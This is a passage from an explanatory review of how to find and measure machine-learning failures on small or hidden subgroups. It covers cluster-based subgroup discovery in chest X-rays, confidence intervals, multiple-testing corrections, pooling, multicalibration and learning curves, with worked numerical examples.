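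Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge the effect of prevalence and point to measures that don't depend on it. Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the discovered subgroups, compared with 0.39 to 0.60 across the recorded ones. After a correction for repeated testing, sensitivity differed significantly from the rest of the data in 7 of the 15 discovered subgroups. AUROC differed significantly only in A5.

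In A5, the subgroup with the lowest accuracy, the model flagged about 98% of the patients with enlarged hearts and about 98% of those without. Its accuracy there was therefore almost the same as the share of patients who had enlarged hearts, 61%. The images shared high scores, and no recorded attribute explained why.

Clustering on predictions can be enough to create such a group. In a group made up of every patient above the model's cut-off, the model would have a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, even if the patients had nothing else in common. AUROC would probably fall too, because patients with similar scores are harder to rank. A5 may therefore be a band of high scores more than a type of patient. Knowing that a positive result means so little for these patients is still useful, but it doesn't tell a developer whose data to collect.

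A10, the pacemaker group, has a different problem. The model gave high scores to both ill and healthy patients, which produced many false alarms at the usual cut-off. But it ranked ill patients above healthy ones about as well as it did in other groups (AUROC 0.87), so adjusting the scores for this group might remove many of the false alarms without any new images.

In subgroup A0, the model missed nine in ten enlarged hearts. An accuracy check would not have revealed the problem, because few patients in the subgroup had an enlarged heart and accuracy was 0.89, above the overall figure. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients like these to a specialist instead of relying on the model.

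The researchers described each cluster by comparing how common each recorded attribute was inside and outside it. They kept statistically significant differences above a set size, roughly equivalent to 65% inside against 50% outside. The strongest associations were with how the image was taken. Clusters rarely mixed frontal with side views, or front-to-back with back-to-front images. Support devices, such as tubes and lines, were also associated with several clusters. Sex was mildly associated with five clusters, and Pacific Islander was the only ethnic category significantly associated with any cluster (A10).

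These associations describe the clusters but don't fully explain the model's failures. Support devices were associated with both A9, where sensitivity was 0.59, and A14, where it was 0.15. Sensitivity across all images with support devices was 0.43, close to the average. A developer who responded to the low sensitivity in A14 by collecting more X-rays with such devices could easily be collecting the wrong data.

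The recorded attributes did not explain some clusters. A6 had no strong association with any attribute, although the model found only 22% of its enlarged hearts. A1 and A13 both consisted largely of side views and had similar profiles, but accuracy differed by six percentage points. A4 and A14 both had support devices, but sensitivity differed by 24 points. Unexplained clusters are probably more common in other datasets, because this one is unusually well documented. Bissoto and colleagues recommend that an expert check the images for a shared feature that nobody recorded. If the expert finds none, the cluster can still serve as a difficult test set for later versions of the model.

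### Inferring attributes that people can read

One way to avoid unexplained clusters is to start with attributes that clinicians understand and estimate them from the image. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CAPRA, which needs a small set of images with recorded attributes, such as the patient's age group or whether a photograph is in focus. A separate predictor for each attribute estimates its value for every image, and the small set shows how far to trust the estimates.

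Suppose the predictor's confidence that a retina photograph is blurred is 90% after CAPRA's first adjustment, but only 70% of the labelled photographs it called blurred really were. CAPRA then takes a weighted average of the two figures, which is 80% if the weights are equal. Keeping a probability instead of a yes or no avoids some of the distortion that comes from assigning each person to their most likely group, as when race is inferred from surnames.

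Li and colleagues tested CAPRA on retina photographs, skin lesions and chest X-rays. For each dataset, they found the attribute on which performance varied most and checked how well CAPRA's groups matched its true values. For retina photographs that attribute was age, and agreement was 83.3%, compared with about 37% for two methods that clustered without readable attributes. For chest X-rays it was the direction of the image, and agreement was 70.5%, compared with 84.2% for ExMap, which clusters maps of the image regions that influenced a prediction. Direction affects the whole image, so clustering may detect it easily without readable attributes.

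They also gave CAPRA's groups to five training methods designed to protect badly served groups, making 15 comparisons over the three datasets. Worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of them. Balanced accuracy, which averages the model's accuracy on each class, rose in 11. The other four were:

| Training method | Dataset | Balanced accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Chest X-rays | 89.5% → 81.0% | 77.7% → 74.5% |
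| GSR | Retina photographs | 76.8% → 72.5% | 61.0% → 64.4% |
| JTT | Chest X-rays | 81.0% → 78.6% | 61.5% → 66.9% |
| GSR | Skin lesions | 58.6% → 58.3% | 34.1% → 41.1% |

DFR, which retrains only the last layer of a network on balanced data, got worse on both measures. It was already the best method for chest X-rays, and Li and colleagues suggest it had less to gain because it already captured the main subgroups. That would explain a small improvement better than a loss of 8.5 points. For the other three rows, whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much average performance a developer would give up to help the worst-served group.

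CAPRA can only find problems that involve an attribute on its list. It would have had no predictor for chest drains if nobody had thought of them. Its estimates can also be wrong about individuals, and Li and colleagues advise against using inferred sensitive attributes in clinical decisions.

Software can measure some attributes directly, without a predictor. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) audited networks that classify faces as male or female. The CIFA framework estimates lighting from brightness and picture quality from the sharpness of edges. It combines these measurements with recorded attributes such as race and age, and ranks the combinations by accuracy.

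On the UTKFace dataset, one network was 92.34% accurate overall and 86.59% accurate on the brightest images, but only 65.91% accurate on the worst combination of attributes. On FairFace, the same type of network was 92.78% accurate overall, 83.38% accurate on low-quality images and 71.74% accurate on the worst combination. As with the intersectional subgroups discussed earlier, checking one attribute at a time missed the largest failures.

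The exact figure of 65.91% may be unreliable. Aslam and colleagues excluded very small groups but do not give the minimum size. The figure would fit 29 correct answers out of 44, and with a group that small the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 78%. The lowest of many noisy results also tends to be lower than the true accuracy. Still, the audit found a gap of at least 7.5 points in all six pairings of network and dataset, so the pattern does not depend on one small group.

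### Whether a discovered subgroup is real

Any method that groups cases partly by their errors will find groups with many errors. Imagine a model that classifies 900 of 1,000 cases correctly, with its 100 mistakes scattered at random. If the clustering gives enough weight to labels and predictions, it can put most of the mistakes in a cluster with very low accuracy, even though those cases have nothing in common except that the model got them wrong.

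New data will expose such a cluster only if the new cases are sorted without regard to whether the model got them right. The original version of Domino uses labels and predictions to help assign new cases to clusters, so new mistakes can end up in the same bad cluster as the old ones. Assigning new cases by their embeddings alone, or by a written description such as "collapsed lung without a drain", is a fairer test. Bissoto and colleagues removed the labels but kept the predictions, which only partly solves the problem.

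They did run two useful checks. In one, they added a bright line and a hospital tag to X-rays so that both were more common in images of enlarged hearts, then trained a new model on the altered images. The search separated the images with neither mark, one mark and both marks. However, the marks were easy to see and strongly linked to the disease, so they were easier to find than most real problems.

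The other check repeated the search with BiomedCLIP, whose embeddings come from biomedical images and text. It again produced a high-scoring cluster, with an accuracy of 0.61, and a cluster marked by pacemakers. But four of the new clusters were associated with lung disease, one consisted of older patients, and the link to body mass index disappeared. A developer can have more confidence in a group that appears with both sets of embeddings, though the high-scoring cluster would probably recur in any search that uses the model's predictions.

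Comparing the clusters with random groups shows how much of a performance gap could be due to chance. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, grouped X-rays by their balance of fine detail and broad shapes. They then made random groups with the same sizes and the same mix of ill and healthy patients. AUROC varied more among the real clusters than among the random groups, sometimes nearly twice as much. But it varied among the random groups too, so a developer who skipped this comparison would have mistaken some chance variation for real differences between clusters. They formed the clusters without using the model's predictions or embeddings, which makes their result harder to dismiss as circular.

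*GH-ESD* (2025) further tests a suspected cause by checking whether errors become more frequent as the feature gets stronger. If blur is the problem, a model should do worse on very blurred images than on slightly blurred ones. A group that contains many errors only because of careless sorting is unlikely to show this trend.

When a search covers many possible groups, some will look bad by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), on audits of language models, treats the groups a search returns as candidates, not confirmed findings. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) guarded against chance results by finding clusters in one part of their data and testing them in another, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. In simulations, the two precautions together kept them from reporting differences that did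 not exist.

Their audit could also be checked against independent data, which is rare in this field. From 2012 to 2023, a Dutch government agency used an algorithm to score students for the risk that they were receiving a grant improperly. The researchers clustered the students without any data on ethnicity or migration. In the worst-treated cluster, students were more often in vocational education, lived close to their parents, and were more often aged 15–18 or 25–50. According to national statistics, these characteristics matched the groups in which students with a non-European migration background were at a disadvantage.

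This is encouraging, but the algorithm's only inputs were type of education, age and distance from parents, so the search mostly recovered the rule that produced the scores. The clusters did not show the connection with migration background. The auditors needed outside statistics for that, and a company auditing its own product may not have any.

### Whether people can make sense of it

A developer has to describe a cluster in words before collecting more data for it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how well people do this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They ran Domino and a similar method called PlaneSpot on an object-detection model, and showed 15 participants 40 groups of photographs that the two methods had picked out. Participants also saw random samples of the model's mistakes for comparison. They wrote 180 descriptions of where they thought the model did badly.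 For each description, the researchers found up to 40 photographs that matched it and measured the model's accuracy on them.

People were more likely to be right when they saw groups from the two algorithms than when they saw random mistakes. But a description that fitted most of the photographs in a group was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few of them. Different people often described the same group differently.

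A group can look coherent and still mislead, because the algorithm has selected for failures. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of stop signs in snow, and the model misses 40 of them, the same 4% error rate as for stop signs in general. A search might return a cluster with 30 of those misses and 10 correct detections. Every photograph in it would show snow and the error rate would be 75%, yet snow would not be the problem. A company that acted on this cluster might needlessly collect more photographs of stop signs in snow. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore recommends using discovery to suggest explanations, then testing each one on all the examples that fit it.

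In medicine, the person writing the description also needs the right training. A radiologist would recognise a missing chest drain, but a software engineer might notice only that the images look different. Even when the description is accurate, the problem may not be a shortage of data. Eyuboglu and colleagues built their trials around three causes of poor performance: rare groups, shortcuts and wrong labels. If the labels are wrong, adding more examples with the same wrong labels would not help, as with the hiring model.

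### Groups too rare to form a cluster

Subgroup discovery works least well for the people whom representation bias is most likely to affect. If a dataset contains only a few of them, they will probably end up inside a larger cluster. The cluster's average accuracy will then hide the model's errors on them, as overall accuracy did for the pregnant patients in the earlier example.

The settings used in real searches make them likely to miss small subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered only clusters with more than 100 images. The smallest subgroup discovered in the study of enlarged hearts had 223 test images, about 1% of the total. Using more clusters could reveal smaller groups, but it would also produce more groups on which the model seems to perform poorly by chance, and leave fewer cases in each group to check.

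Rare groups may also be poorly represented in the outside model that supplies the embeddings. Eyuboglu and colleagues raise this concern about models trained on web images and text. They ask whether a search based on such models is less likely to identify underrepresented groups, but did not test this. They also warn that a tool like Domino could give developers a false sense of security, and advise testing on accurately labelled, representative data as well.

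Halimi and colleagues argue that embeddings can also miss problems because networks learn to ignore variations such as image noise, so two X-rays may have similar embeddings even though one has a defect that causes errors. They put every cluster of fewer than 10 images into one pool of outliers. The model's AUROC was often much lower in this pool than in the main clusters, though it was higher for two diseases in a Spanish dataset. The pool mixes unrelated cases, so it can't define a subgroup, but it gives clinicians a short list of unusual images to examine by hand. Finding people who are missing from the dataset altogether requires comparing it with outside information about the target population.

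## Measuring performance in small subgroups

Subgroups that are scarce in the training set are also scarce in a randomly drawn test set, so harm to them is the hardest to measure. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) set aside 30% of a US census dataset, or about 14,650 people, for testing. About 130 of them (0.9%) belonged to the smallest racial group, and about 15 (0.1%) to the oldest age group.

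Groups shrink even faster when testers combine attributes. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used test sets of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes. One contained 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of sex, age and race, eight had fewer than ten patients and nearly half had fewer than 25. Analysts often leave such groups out or merge them into "other", so any harm to them does not appear in the results.

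### How uncertain a small sample is

Suppose a model is right about 24 of the 30 patients in a subgroup, an accuracy of 80%. Another 30 patients from the same subgroup would probably give a different figure. The variance of a subgroup's average score is the variance of the individual scores divided by the number of cases, a rule that *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) gives as a reason for caution about sparse groups. For an accuracy p measured on n cases, the usual 95% interval is:

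p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

| Cases | 95% interval around a measured accuracy of 80% |
|---|---|
| 10 | ± 25 points |
| 30 | ± 14 points |
| 100 | ± 8 points |
| 1,000 | ± 2.5 points |

With 30 cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 94%. Halving the interval takes four times as many cases.

The formula is unreliable for the smallest groups. If a model were right about all six Hispanic women over 80, the formula would give an accuracy of 100% with no uncertainty. An exact calculation gives an interval from 54% to 100%.

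A subgroup may also contain less usable data than its size suggests. Sensitivity is measured only in people who are ill, so a subgroup of 300 patients with a 10% disease rate provides only 30 cases. Several records from one person also provide less information than the same number from different people. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed 4,282 recordings of 105 speakers from Koenecke's audit of speech recognition. When they treated every recording as independent, they found evidence of an effect specific to certain combinations of race and gender. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, the intervals became much wider and that evidence disappeared.

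### How many cases it takes to detect a gap

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Suppose a model is 90% accurate for one subgroup and 85% accurate for another, and testers want 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. The number of cases they need in each subgroup is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. If each subgroup makes up 1% of the population, testers would have to draw about 68,000 random records to get 680 cases of each. Comparing one such subgroup with everyone else takes fewer, about 400 cases from the subgroup or 40,000 records in total, because the other 99% supply more than enough cases.

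With only 100 cases in each subgroup, the test would detect the five-point gap about 19% of the time. Large gaps take far fewer cases to detect. About 60 per subgroup is enough to tell 90% from 70%.

When groups are small, finding no significant gap between them is weak evidence of equal treatment. Herlihy and colleagues tested a model that chose patients for extra care after they left hospital. They found no significant differences between groups in the share of high-risk patients the model missed, but the intervals around their estimates were so wide that they attributed the result to the sample size and did not conclude that the groups fared equally.

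If a regulator faults a model only for statistically significant gaps, a company can pass by testing on very few people. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes fairness metrics, built on hypothesis tests, that encourage developers to gather more data instead. One rule with this effect would require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for accuracy to exceed a set standard. If the standard is 75% and measured accuracy is 80%, a model tested on 30 cases would fail because the interval starts at 66%, but it would pass with 1,000 cases because the interval would start at 77.5%.

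Testers can avoid drawing tens of thousands of records if they seek out members of the subgroup, as Buolamwini and Gebru did for *Gender Shades*. They still need a representative sample of those members, because the intervals above account only for random sampling error. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) drew biased samples from 68,371 chatbot replies that users had rated. Replies that users had rejected were about twice as likely to be drawn as others. The resulting error did not shrink as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals missed the true value far more than 5% of the time. A hospital that tests its model mostly on cases that drew complaints would have the same problem.

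### False alarms from repeated tests

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no real difference. If testers check 20 subgroups with independent tests and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Tests on overlapping subgroups, such as women and older women, are not independent, so the chance differs, but the expected number of false alarms is still one.

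The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 subgroups, each test uses a level of 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less even if the subgroups overlap. This stricter level requires more data, raising the 680 cases needed per subgroup to about 1,300.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subgroups. Testers sort the p-values (each the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference) from smallest to largest. To keep this share to 10% when testing 20 subgroups, they compare the smallest p-value with 10% × 1/20, the next with 10% × 2/20, and so on. They find the last p-value that is at or below its limit, then flag its subgroup and all those before it. If the four smallest p-values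 are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.030 and the rest are above 0.10, the first four limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so testers flag three subgroups. With Bonferroni at 10%, they would flag only the first.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, argue that the right correction depends on the claim. Wrongly certifying that a model works for a subgroup is worse than wrongly flagging a problem, so they require certificates to hold for all subgroups at once and use Benjamini–Hochberg for flags. For certificates they use the bootstrap, which repeatedly samples from the test records, with repeats allowed, and recalculates every subgroup's result each time. The largest deviations across the subgroups determine a margin of error that covers all of them. Overlapping subgroups share records, so their results are correlated and the margin can be narrower than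 Bonferroni's.

They applied the method to COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, using records of 6,781 people and dozens of overlapping groups defined by race, sex and age. They looked for groups whose false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk, was more than five percentage points above average. Among Black defendants, the high rates were concentrated among the young, and the method also flagged nearly every other group under 25, so an audit by race alone would have missed the role of age.

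These guarantees hold only for large samples. In one of Cherian and Candès's simulations, a method meant to issue one or more false certificates at most 10% of the time did so 14.5% of the time with 100 records, 17% with 400 and 9.5% with 1,600.

### Why the largest gap is exaggerated

Reports often summarise an audit by the gap between the best-served and worst-served subgroups. Chance inflates this gap, because the highest score is usually partly due to good luck and the lowest partly due to bad luck. If a model is exactly 80% accurate in each of 20 subgroups, and testers check 30 people from each, the best and worst results will differ by about 27 percentage points on average. With 1,000 people from each, the difference will be about five points.

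Lum and colleagues examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the largest gap and the variance, and found that all six overstate the true differences. In their simulations, the error grew as they divided the same 5,000 people into more groups. A model could therefore seem less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even if the true differences were the same. A developer who relied on the inflated figure might give up accuracy to correct differences that did not exist.

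The variance is the easiest of the six to correct:

measured variance between groups = true variance + average sampling variance

In one simulation, 100 groups of 50 people each had a true accuracy of 80%. The sampling variance for each group is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, so the measured accuracies had a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points even though the groups' true accuracies were identical. Subtracting 0.0032 from the measured variance removes the sampling error on average. If the result is negative, analysts set it to zero.

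A bootstrap confidence interval for the corrected figure needs a second correction, because the bootstrap resamples results that already contain chance variation and adds more. When Lum and colleagues made only one correction, intervals labelled 95% never contained the true variance if the groups were equal, and contained it 60–68% of the time if they differed. Making both corrections raised this to between 93% and 99.7%.

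Before the correction, the sensitivity of a model that predicted whether people in the census dataset earned more than $50,000 seemed to differ significantly between racial groups and between age groups. After the correction, neither difference was statistically significant. The model's sensitivity could still differ between groups, because even a large gap can go undetected in groups of 15 people.

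### Borrowing strength from related subgroups

Six patients say little about a model's accuracy for Hispanic women over 80, but the test set has hundreds of other women over 80, as well as younger Hispanic women. Statisticians can combine the evidence in a hierarchical model, which treats the subgroups' true accuracies as varying around a common value. The estimate for each subgroup is then a weighted average:

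estimate = w × subgroup's own result + (1 − w) × common value

w = variance between subgroups / (variance between subgroups + sampling variance)

The fewer cases a subgroup has, the more its estimated accuracy depends on the average across subgroups. Suppose subgroups' true accuracies vary around 85% with a standard deviation of five points, and one subgroup has a measured accuracy of 70%. With 30 cases, the weight w on that measured accuracy is about 0.37 and the estimate is 79%. With 1,000 cases, w is about 0.95 and the estimate is 71%.

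Pooling works well on average but poorly for a truly unusual subgroup. If the model's true accuracy is 70% for the subgroup those 30 patients came from, the pooled estimate will typically be about nine points too high. An auditor looking for the worst-served people should report the subgroup's own result and its interval beside the pooled estimate, and treat a large difference between the two estimates as a reason to test more members of the subgroup.

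Herlihy and colleagues used a more flexible version called structured regression. They predicted each subgroup's result from its sex, age band and race, along with facts such as its average number of earlier hospital visits. They also gave each subgroup its own term, so the regression could represent a subgroup that fits no general pattern. A penalty pulls these terms towards zero unless the data support them. With no penalty, the method returns each subgroup's own result, and with a very large one it gives every subgroup the same value. They chose the penalty strength that gave the best predictions on held-out data.

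The estimates were tested by treating 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population and repeatedly drawing test sets of 5,000. For groups of 25 or fewer, structured regression was much more accurate than calculating each group's result separately, and two simpler methods of pooling did about as well as structured regression. The confidence intervals from structured regression were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true values about as often as they should. Another method gave even narrower intervals, but they missed the true values too often.

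Structured regression can understate the error rate of a badly served group. In the speech-recognition data, it pulled the estimated error rate for Black men, the worst-served group, down towards the average, and did so more strongly when the researchers counted speakers instead of recordings. The risk is greatest when the harm appears only in a combination of attributes, as in the earlier example where separate checks by sex and by race showed no gap. Only the terms for exact combinations can capture such a difference, and the penalty may remove those terms when groups are small.

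### Using predictions to stretch a few labels

Often the labels are what is scarce. A hospital may have thousands of X-rays from a subgroup but confirmed diagnoses for only 30. Prediction-powered inference uses a second source, such as another model, to predict how the model under test will do on every case. The labelled cases then correct the predictions:

estimate = average predicted score on all cases + average of (actual − predicted score) on labelled cases

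If the average prediction is 70% and the model does four points better than predicted on the labelled cases, the estimate is 74%.

Kawano and colleagues combined this with pooling to estimate how accurately Microsoft's language model phi-4 answered 34 types of question. They used about 27 graded answers per type, along with predictions based on the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. They then checked the estimates against phi-4's results on all 9,324 questions.

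| Information used | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Graded answers from that type only | 8.2 points |
| + predictions for every question | 7.4 points |
| + pooling across types, guided by each type's average difficulty | 6.1 points |
| + closer pooling of types from the same benchmark | 5.9 points |

Reducing the error from 8.2 to 5.9 points without predictions would require grading about twice as many answers. Pooling alone barely helped, because pulling every type towards one average ignored how much the types differed in difficulty. Most of the gain came from knowing something about each type in advance.

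Poor predictions can make estimates less accurate. When Kawano and colleagues based predictions on the answers of a single small model specialised in mathematics, basic prediction-powered inference raised the error to 10.6 points, while a version that gives less weight to weak predictions kept it at 8.0. They also warn that pooling on the wrong assumptions reduces precision most in small groups, whose estimates rely most on information from other groups. Their groups were types of question, and predictions may work less well for underrepresented people if the model that makes them was also trained on little data about such people.

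### Auditing a very large number of subgroups

Pooling still starts from a list of subgroups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) instead considers every subgroup that a chosen kind of rule can define, such as all combinations of protected attributes. The rules must be limited, because otherwise any imperfect model would count as unfair to the "group" of people it misclassified.

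They call a model fair if every subgroup satisfies this condition:

subgroup's share of the population × gap between its rate and the overall rate ≤ tolerance

The rate can be how often the model predicts "yes", or its false positive rate, in which case the share counts only members whose true answer is "no". With a tolerance of 0.01, a subgroup with a 50% share can have a gap of at most two points, and one with a 5% share can have a gap of up to 20 points. A subgroup with a 1% share gets no protection, since even a gap of 100 points would pass. Wang and colleagues object that this gives the least weight to underrepresented groups, which should arguably be the focus. Kearns and colleagues reply in effect that nobody can reliably estimate the gap for a tiny group, so a guarantee has to allow for size.

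The number of subgroups is itself a small obstacle, because the data needed grows only with the logarithm of that number. Going from ten yes-or-no attributes to 20 multiplies the subgroups by about 1,000 but at most doubles the data. Suppose auditors want to estimate, to within one percentage point, the fraction of all records that belong to a given subgroup and that the model gets wrong. By a standard bound, they need about 18,000 records for one subgroup, 53,000 for 1,000 subgroups and 88,000 for a million to have 95% confidence that every estimate is that close.

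But a subgroup with a 1% share can fit entirely within one percentage point of all records. With 1,000 subgroups, the same bound requires about 2,100 members of each to estimate every subgroup's error rate to within five points. If the smallest subgroup has a 1% share, getting that many of its members would take about 210,000 random records.

Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can always find the worst subgroup. Ordinary machine learning often works, however. An auditor trains a second classifier to predict the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If it predicts them better than a constant guess, the model treats the people it picks out differently from everyone else.

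### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) sets a related standard for models that predict probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among people it predicts have a 20% risk of a condition, about 20% turn out to have it, and likewise for every other prediction. A model can be calibrated for a group while ignoring differences within it. For example, a lender could predict that everyone in a poor neighbourhood has that neighbourhood's average chance of repaying a loan. The predictions would be calibrated for the neighbourhood but far too low for residents with steady incomes.

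Multicalibration requires predictions to be approximately calibrated in every subgroup from a chosen collection, including overlapping ones. If the chosen rules can identify residents with steady incomes from the lender's records, the predictions must be approximately calibrated for those residents too. The algorithm looks within each subgroup for people with similar predictions whose average outcome differs from those predictions. It shifts their predictions towards that average and repeats until it finds no more such differences. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this sacrifices almost no overall accuracy.

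The guarantee covers only subgroups that the recorded data can identify and whose population share is at least a set minimum, γ. It says nothing about a hidden subgroup that the available features cannot pick out. It also takes the recorded outcomes as correct, so it does not remove label bias. With ε as the permitted calibration error, their algorithm needs a number of examples proportional to at most:

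log(number of subgroups) / (ε^5.5 × γ^1.5)

Lowering the minimum share from 10% to 1% therefore multiplies this bound by about 32, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by about 45.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) later used a different measure of error and proved that about 1/ε³ examples are necessary and sufficient for multicalibration, ignoring slower-growing factors, when the number of subgroups can grow as the permitted error ε shrinks. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary calibration, which needs about 1/ε² examples. For a fixed list of subgroups, 1/ε² is enough, though the amount can still be large if the subgroups overlap in many ways. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) extends the lower bound to more complex predictions, for which the exponent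 is even higher.

The measure behind the 1/ε³ result weights each subgroup's error by the subgroup's size, much as Kearns and colleagues do. A subgroup that makes up 1% of the population can therefore never exceed a permitted error of 0.01, however wrong the predictions for it are. Protecting it requires a much smaller permitted error, and lowering the limit from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about 1,000 times as much data.

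## Testing whether a shortage of data is the cause

Once testers have confirmed that a model does worse for a subgroup, they still need to find out whether more examples would help. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts:

error = noise + model bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the recorded features. If two patients have identical records and only one dies, no rule can be right about both. Model bias is the extra error of a model too simple to express the best rule, such as the scoring model that could not reverse a symptom's meaning for one group. ("Bias" is a statistical term here and does not imply unfairness.) Variance is the error that comes from training on one particular sample of patients, since a different sample would have produced a somewhat different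 model.

The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, model bias and variance. For yes-or-no predictions, the formula weights these parts, because when the typical answer is wrong, a model that departs from it is right.

| Cause of the gap | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Model bias | A more flexible model narrows the gap on the same data | A better model |
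| Variance | Predictions for the group change from one training sample to another, and its error falls as examples are added | More examples from the group |
| Noise | People with similar records have different outcomes, and the group's error stays high whatever the model | Better or additional measurements |

Variance is the easiest to estimate, because a developer can retrain the model on many random resamples of the data and count how often its predictions change for each group. No method can reliably estimate noise without assumptions about the data. But noise is the same for two models tested on the same people, so any difference between their gaps must come from model bias or variance.

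Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, even the best model will have an error gap between them on average. Closing the gap requires either new information or a model that makes more errors than it needs to.

### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve shows how error falls as the training set grows. For many kinds of model, it roughly follows this formula once there are enough examples:

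error = c + a / nᵇ

Here n is the number of examples from the group, and a and b describe how fast the error falls. The floor, c, is the error that would remain with unlimited data, which consists of noise and any lasting model bias.

Suppose a model that reads skin photographs has an error rate of 10% for most patients but 20% for both teenagers and people over 80. The training set has 1,000 examples from each of these two groups. The developer retrains the model with only 250 and then 500 examples from each group, keeping everyone else's. The figures are invented, and the last two rows are forecasts from the formula:

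| Examples from the group | Error, teenagers | Error, over 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 30.0% | 21.0% |
| 500 | 24.1% | 20.4% |
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 4,000 | 15.0% | 19.5% |
| 100,000 | 11.0% | 19.1% |

The two groups have the same gap today, but only the teenagers would benefit much from more data. Doubling their examples twice cut their error by 5.9 points and then by 4.1, so each gain is about 0.71 times the previous one. If that continues, all further doublings together would cut the error by about 10 more points (4.1 × 0.71 / (1 − 0.71)). The same calculation gives about one point for people over 80, who probably need a better model or better measurements.

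A steep curve is a good reason to collect more data, but with real data, any forecast of where the curve will level off is only rough. Chen and colleagues averaged 50 runs at each size and still warn that this floor is hard to estimate.

One test of the method used census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000. The model missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, and increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut this gap by 40%. With the full dataset, the model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. The fitted curves suggest that unlimited data would reduce this six-point gap to about four points.

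The gap in false alarms was about eight points and was forecast to stay at eight with unlimited data, so more of the same data would probably not reduce it. Better measurements might help with the missed high earners. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but 15.7% of high-earning men, a much wider gap than in other jobs. Chen and colleagues suggest recording managerial jobs in more detail.

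In another experiment, a model predicted book ratings from the text of reviews. Its mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. The learning curves suggested that more reviews for the less represented gender could remove the gap entirely, but the experiment did not test this forecast by collecting those reviews.

Group size alone would have been a poor guide to error in their third test, which involved predicting deaths in intensive care. White patients made up 70.8% of the data, but error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%.

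### Changing a subgroup's share

A learning curve shows whether more data would help, but the extra data may not have to come from the subgroup itself. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this by varying each subgroup's share of the training data while keeping the total number of examples fixed. They used chest X-rays (to detect fluid around the lungs), photographs of skin lesions (to detect cancer) and online comments (to detect toxic ones). For each attribute, they split the data into two subgroups and trained on 11 mixtures, raising one subgroup's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

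They then fitted a straight line to each subgroup's balanced accuracy. The slopes ranged from about 0 to 0.14, where 0.14 means that accuracy rises by 14 percentage points as allocation goes from 0% to 100%. Some of the results from retraining the whole model were:

| Data | Attribute | Rise in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the photograph | 12.9 |
| Skin lesions | Location on the body | 8.2 |
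| Skin lesions | Sex | 5.8 |
| Comments | Mentions sexual orientation | 9.4 |
| Comments | Mentions race | 3.7 |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 3.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 |
| Chest X-rays | Under or over 60 | 0.9 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-White | −0.3 |

Random splits of the data gave slopes between −1.0 and 0.8 points, so the slopes in the last three rows are close to what chance would produce. When the researchers retrained only the model's last layer, the largest slope was 2.0 points.

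None of three common explanations for the differences held consistently across the datasets. The explanations were that a subgroup gains more if it was rare in the earlier training data, if the model initially did badly on it, or if positive and negative cases were unbalanced. In the comments data, however, the subgroups on which the model had done worst did gain more.

### Latent separation

Alloula and colleagues propose that allocation matters when a model represents two subgroups differently even if they have the same label. They call this latent separation and measure it with the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

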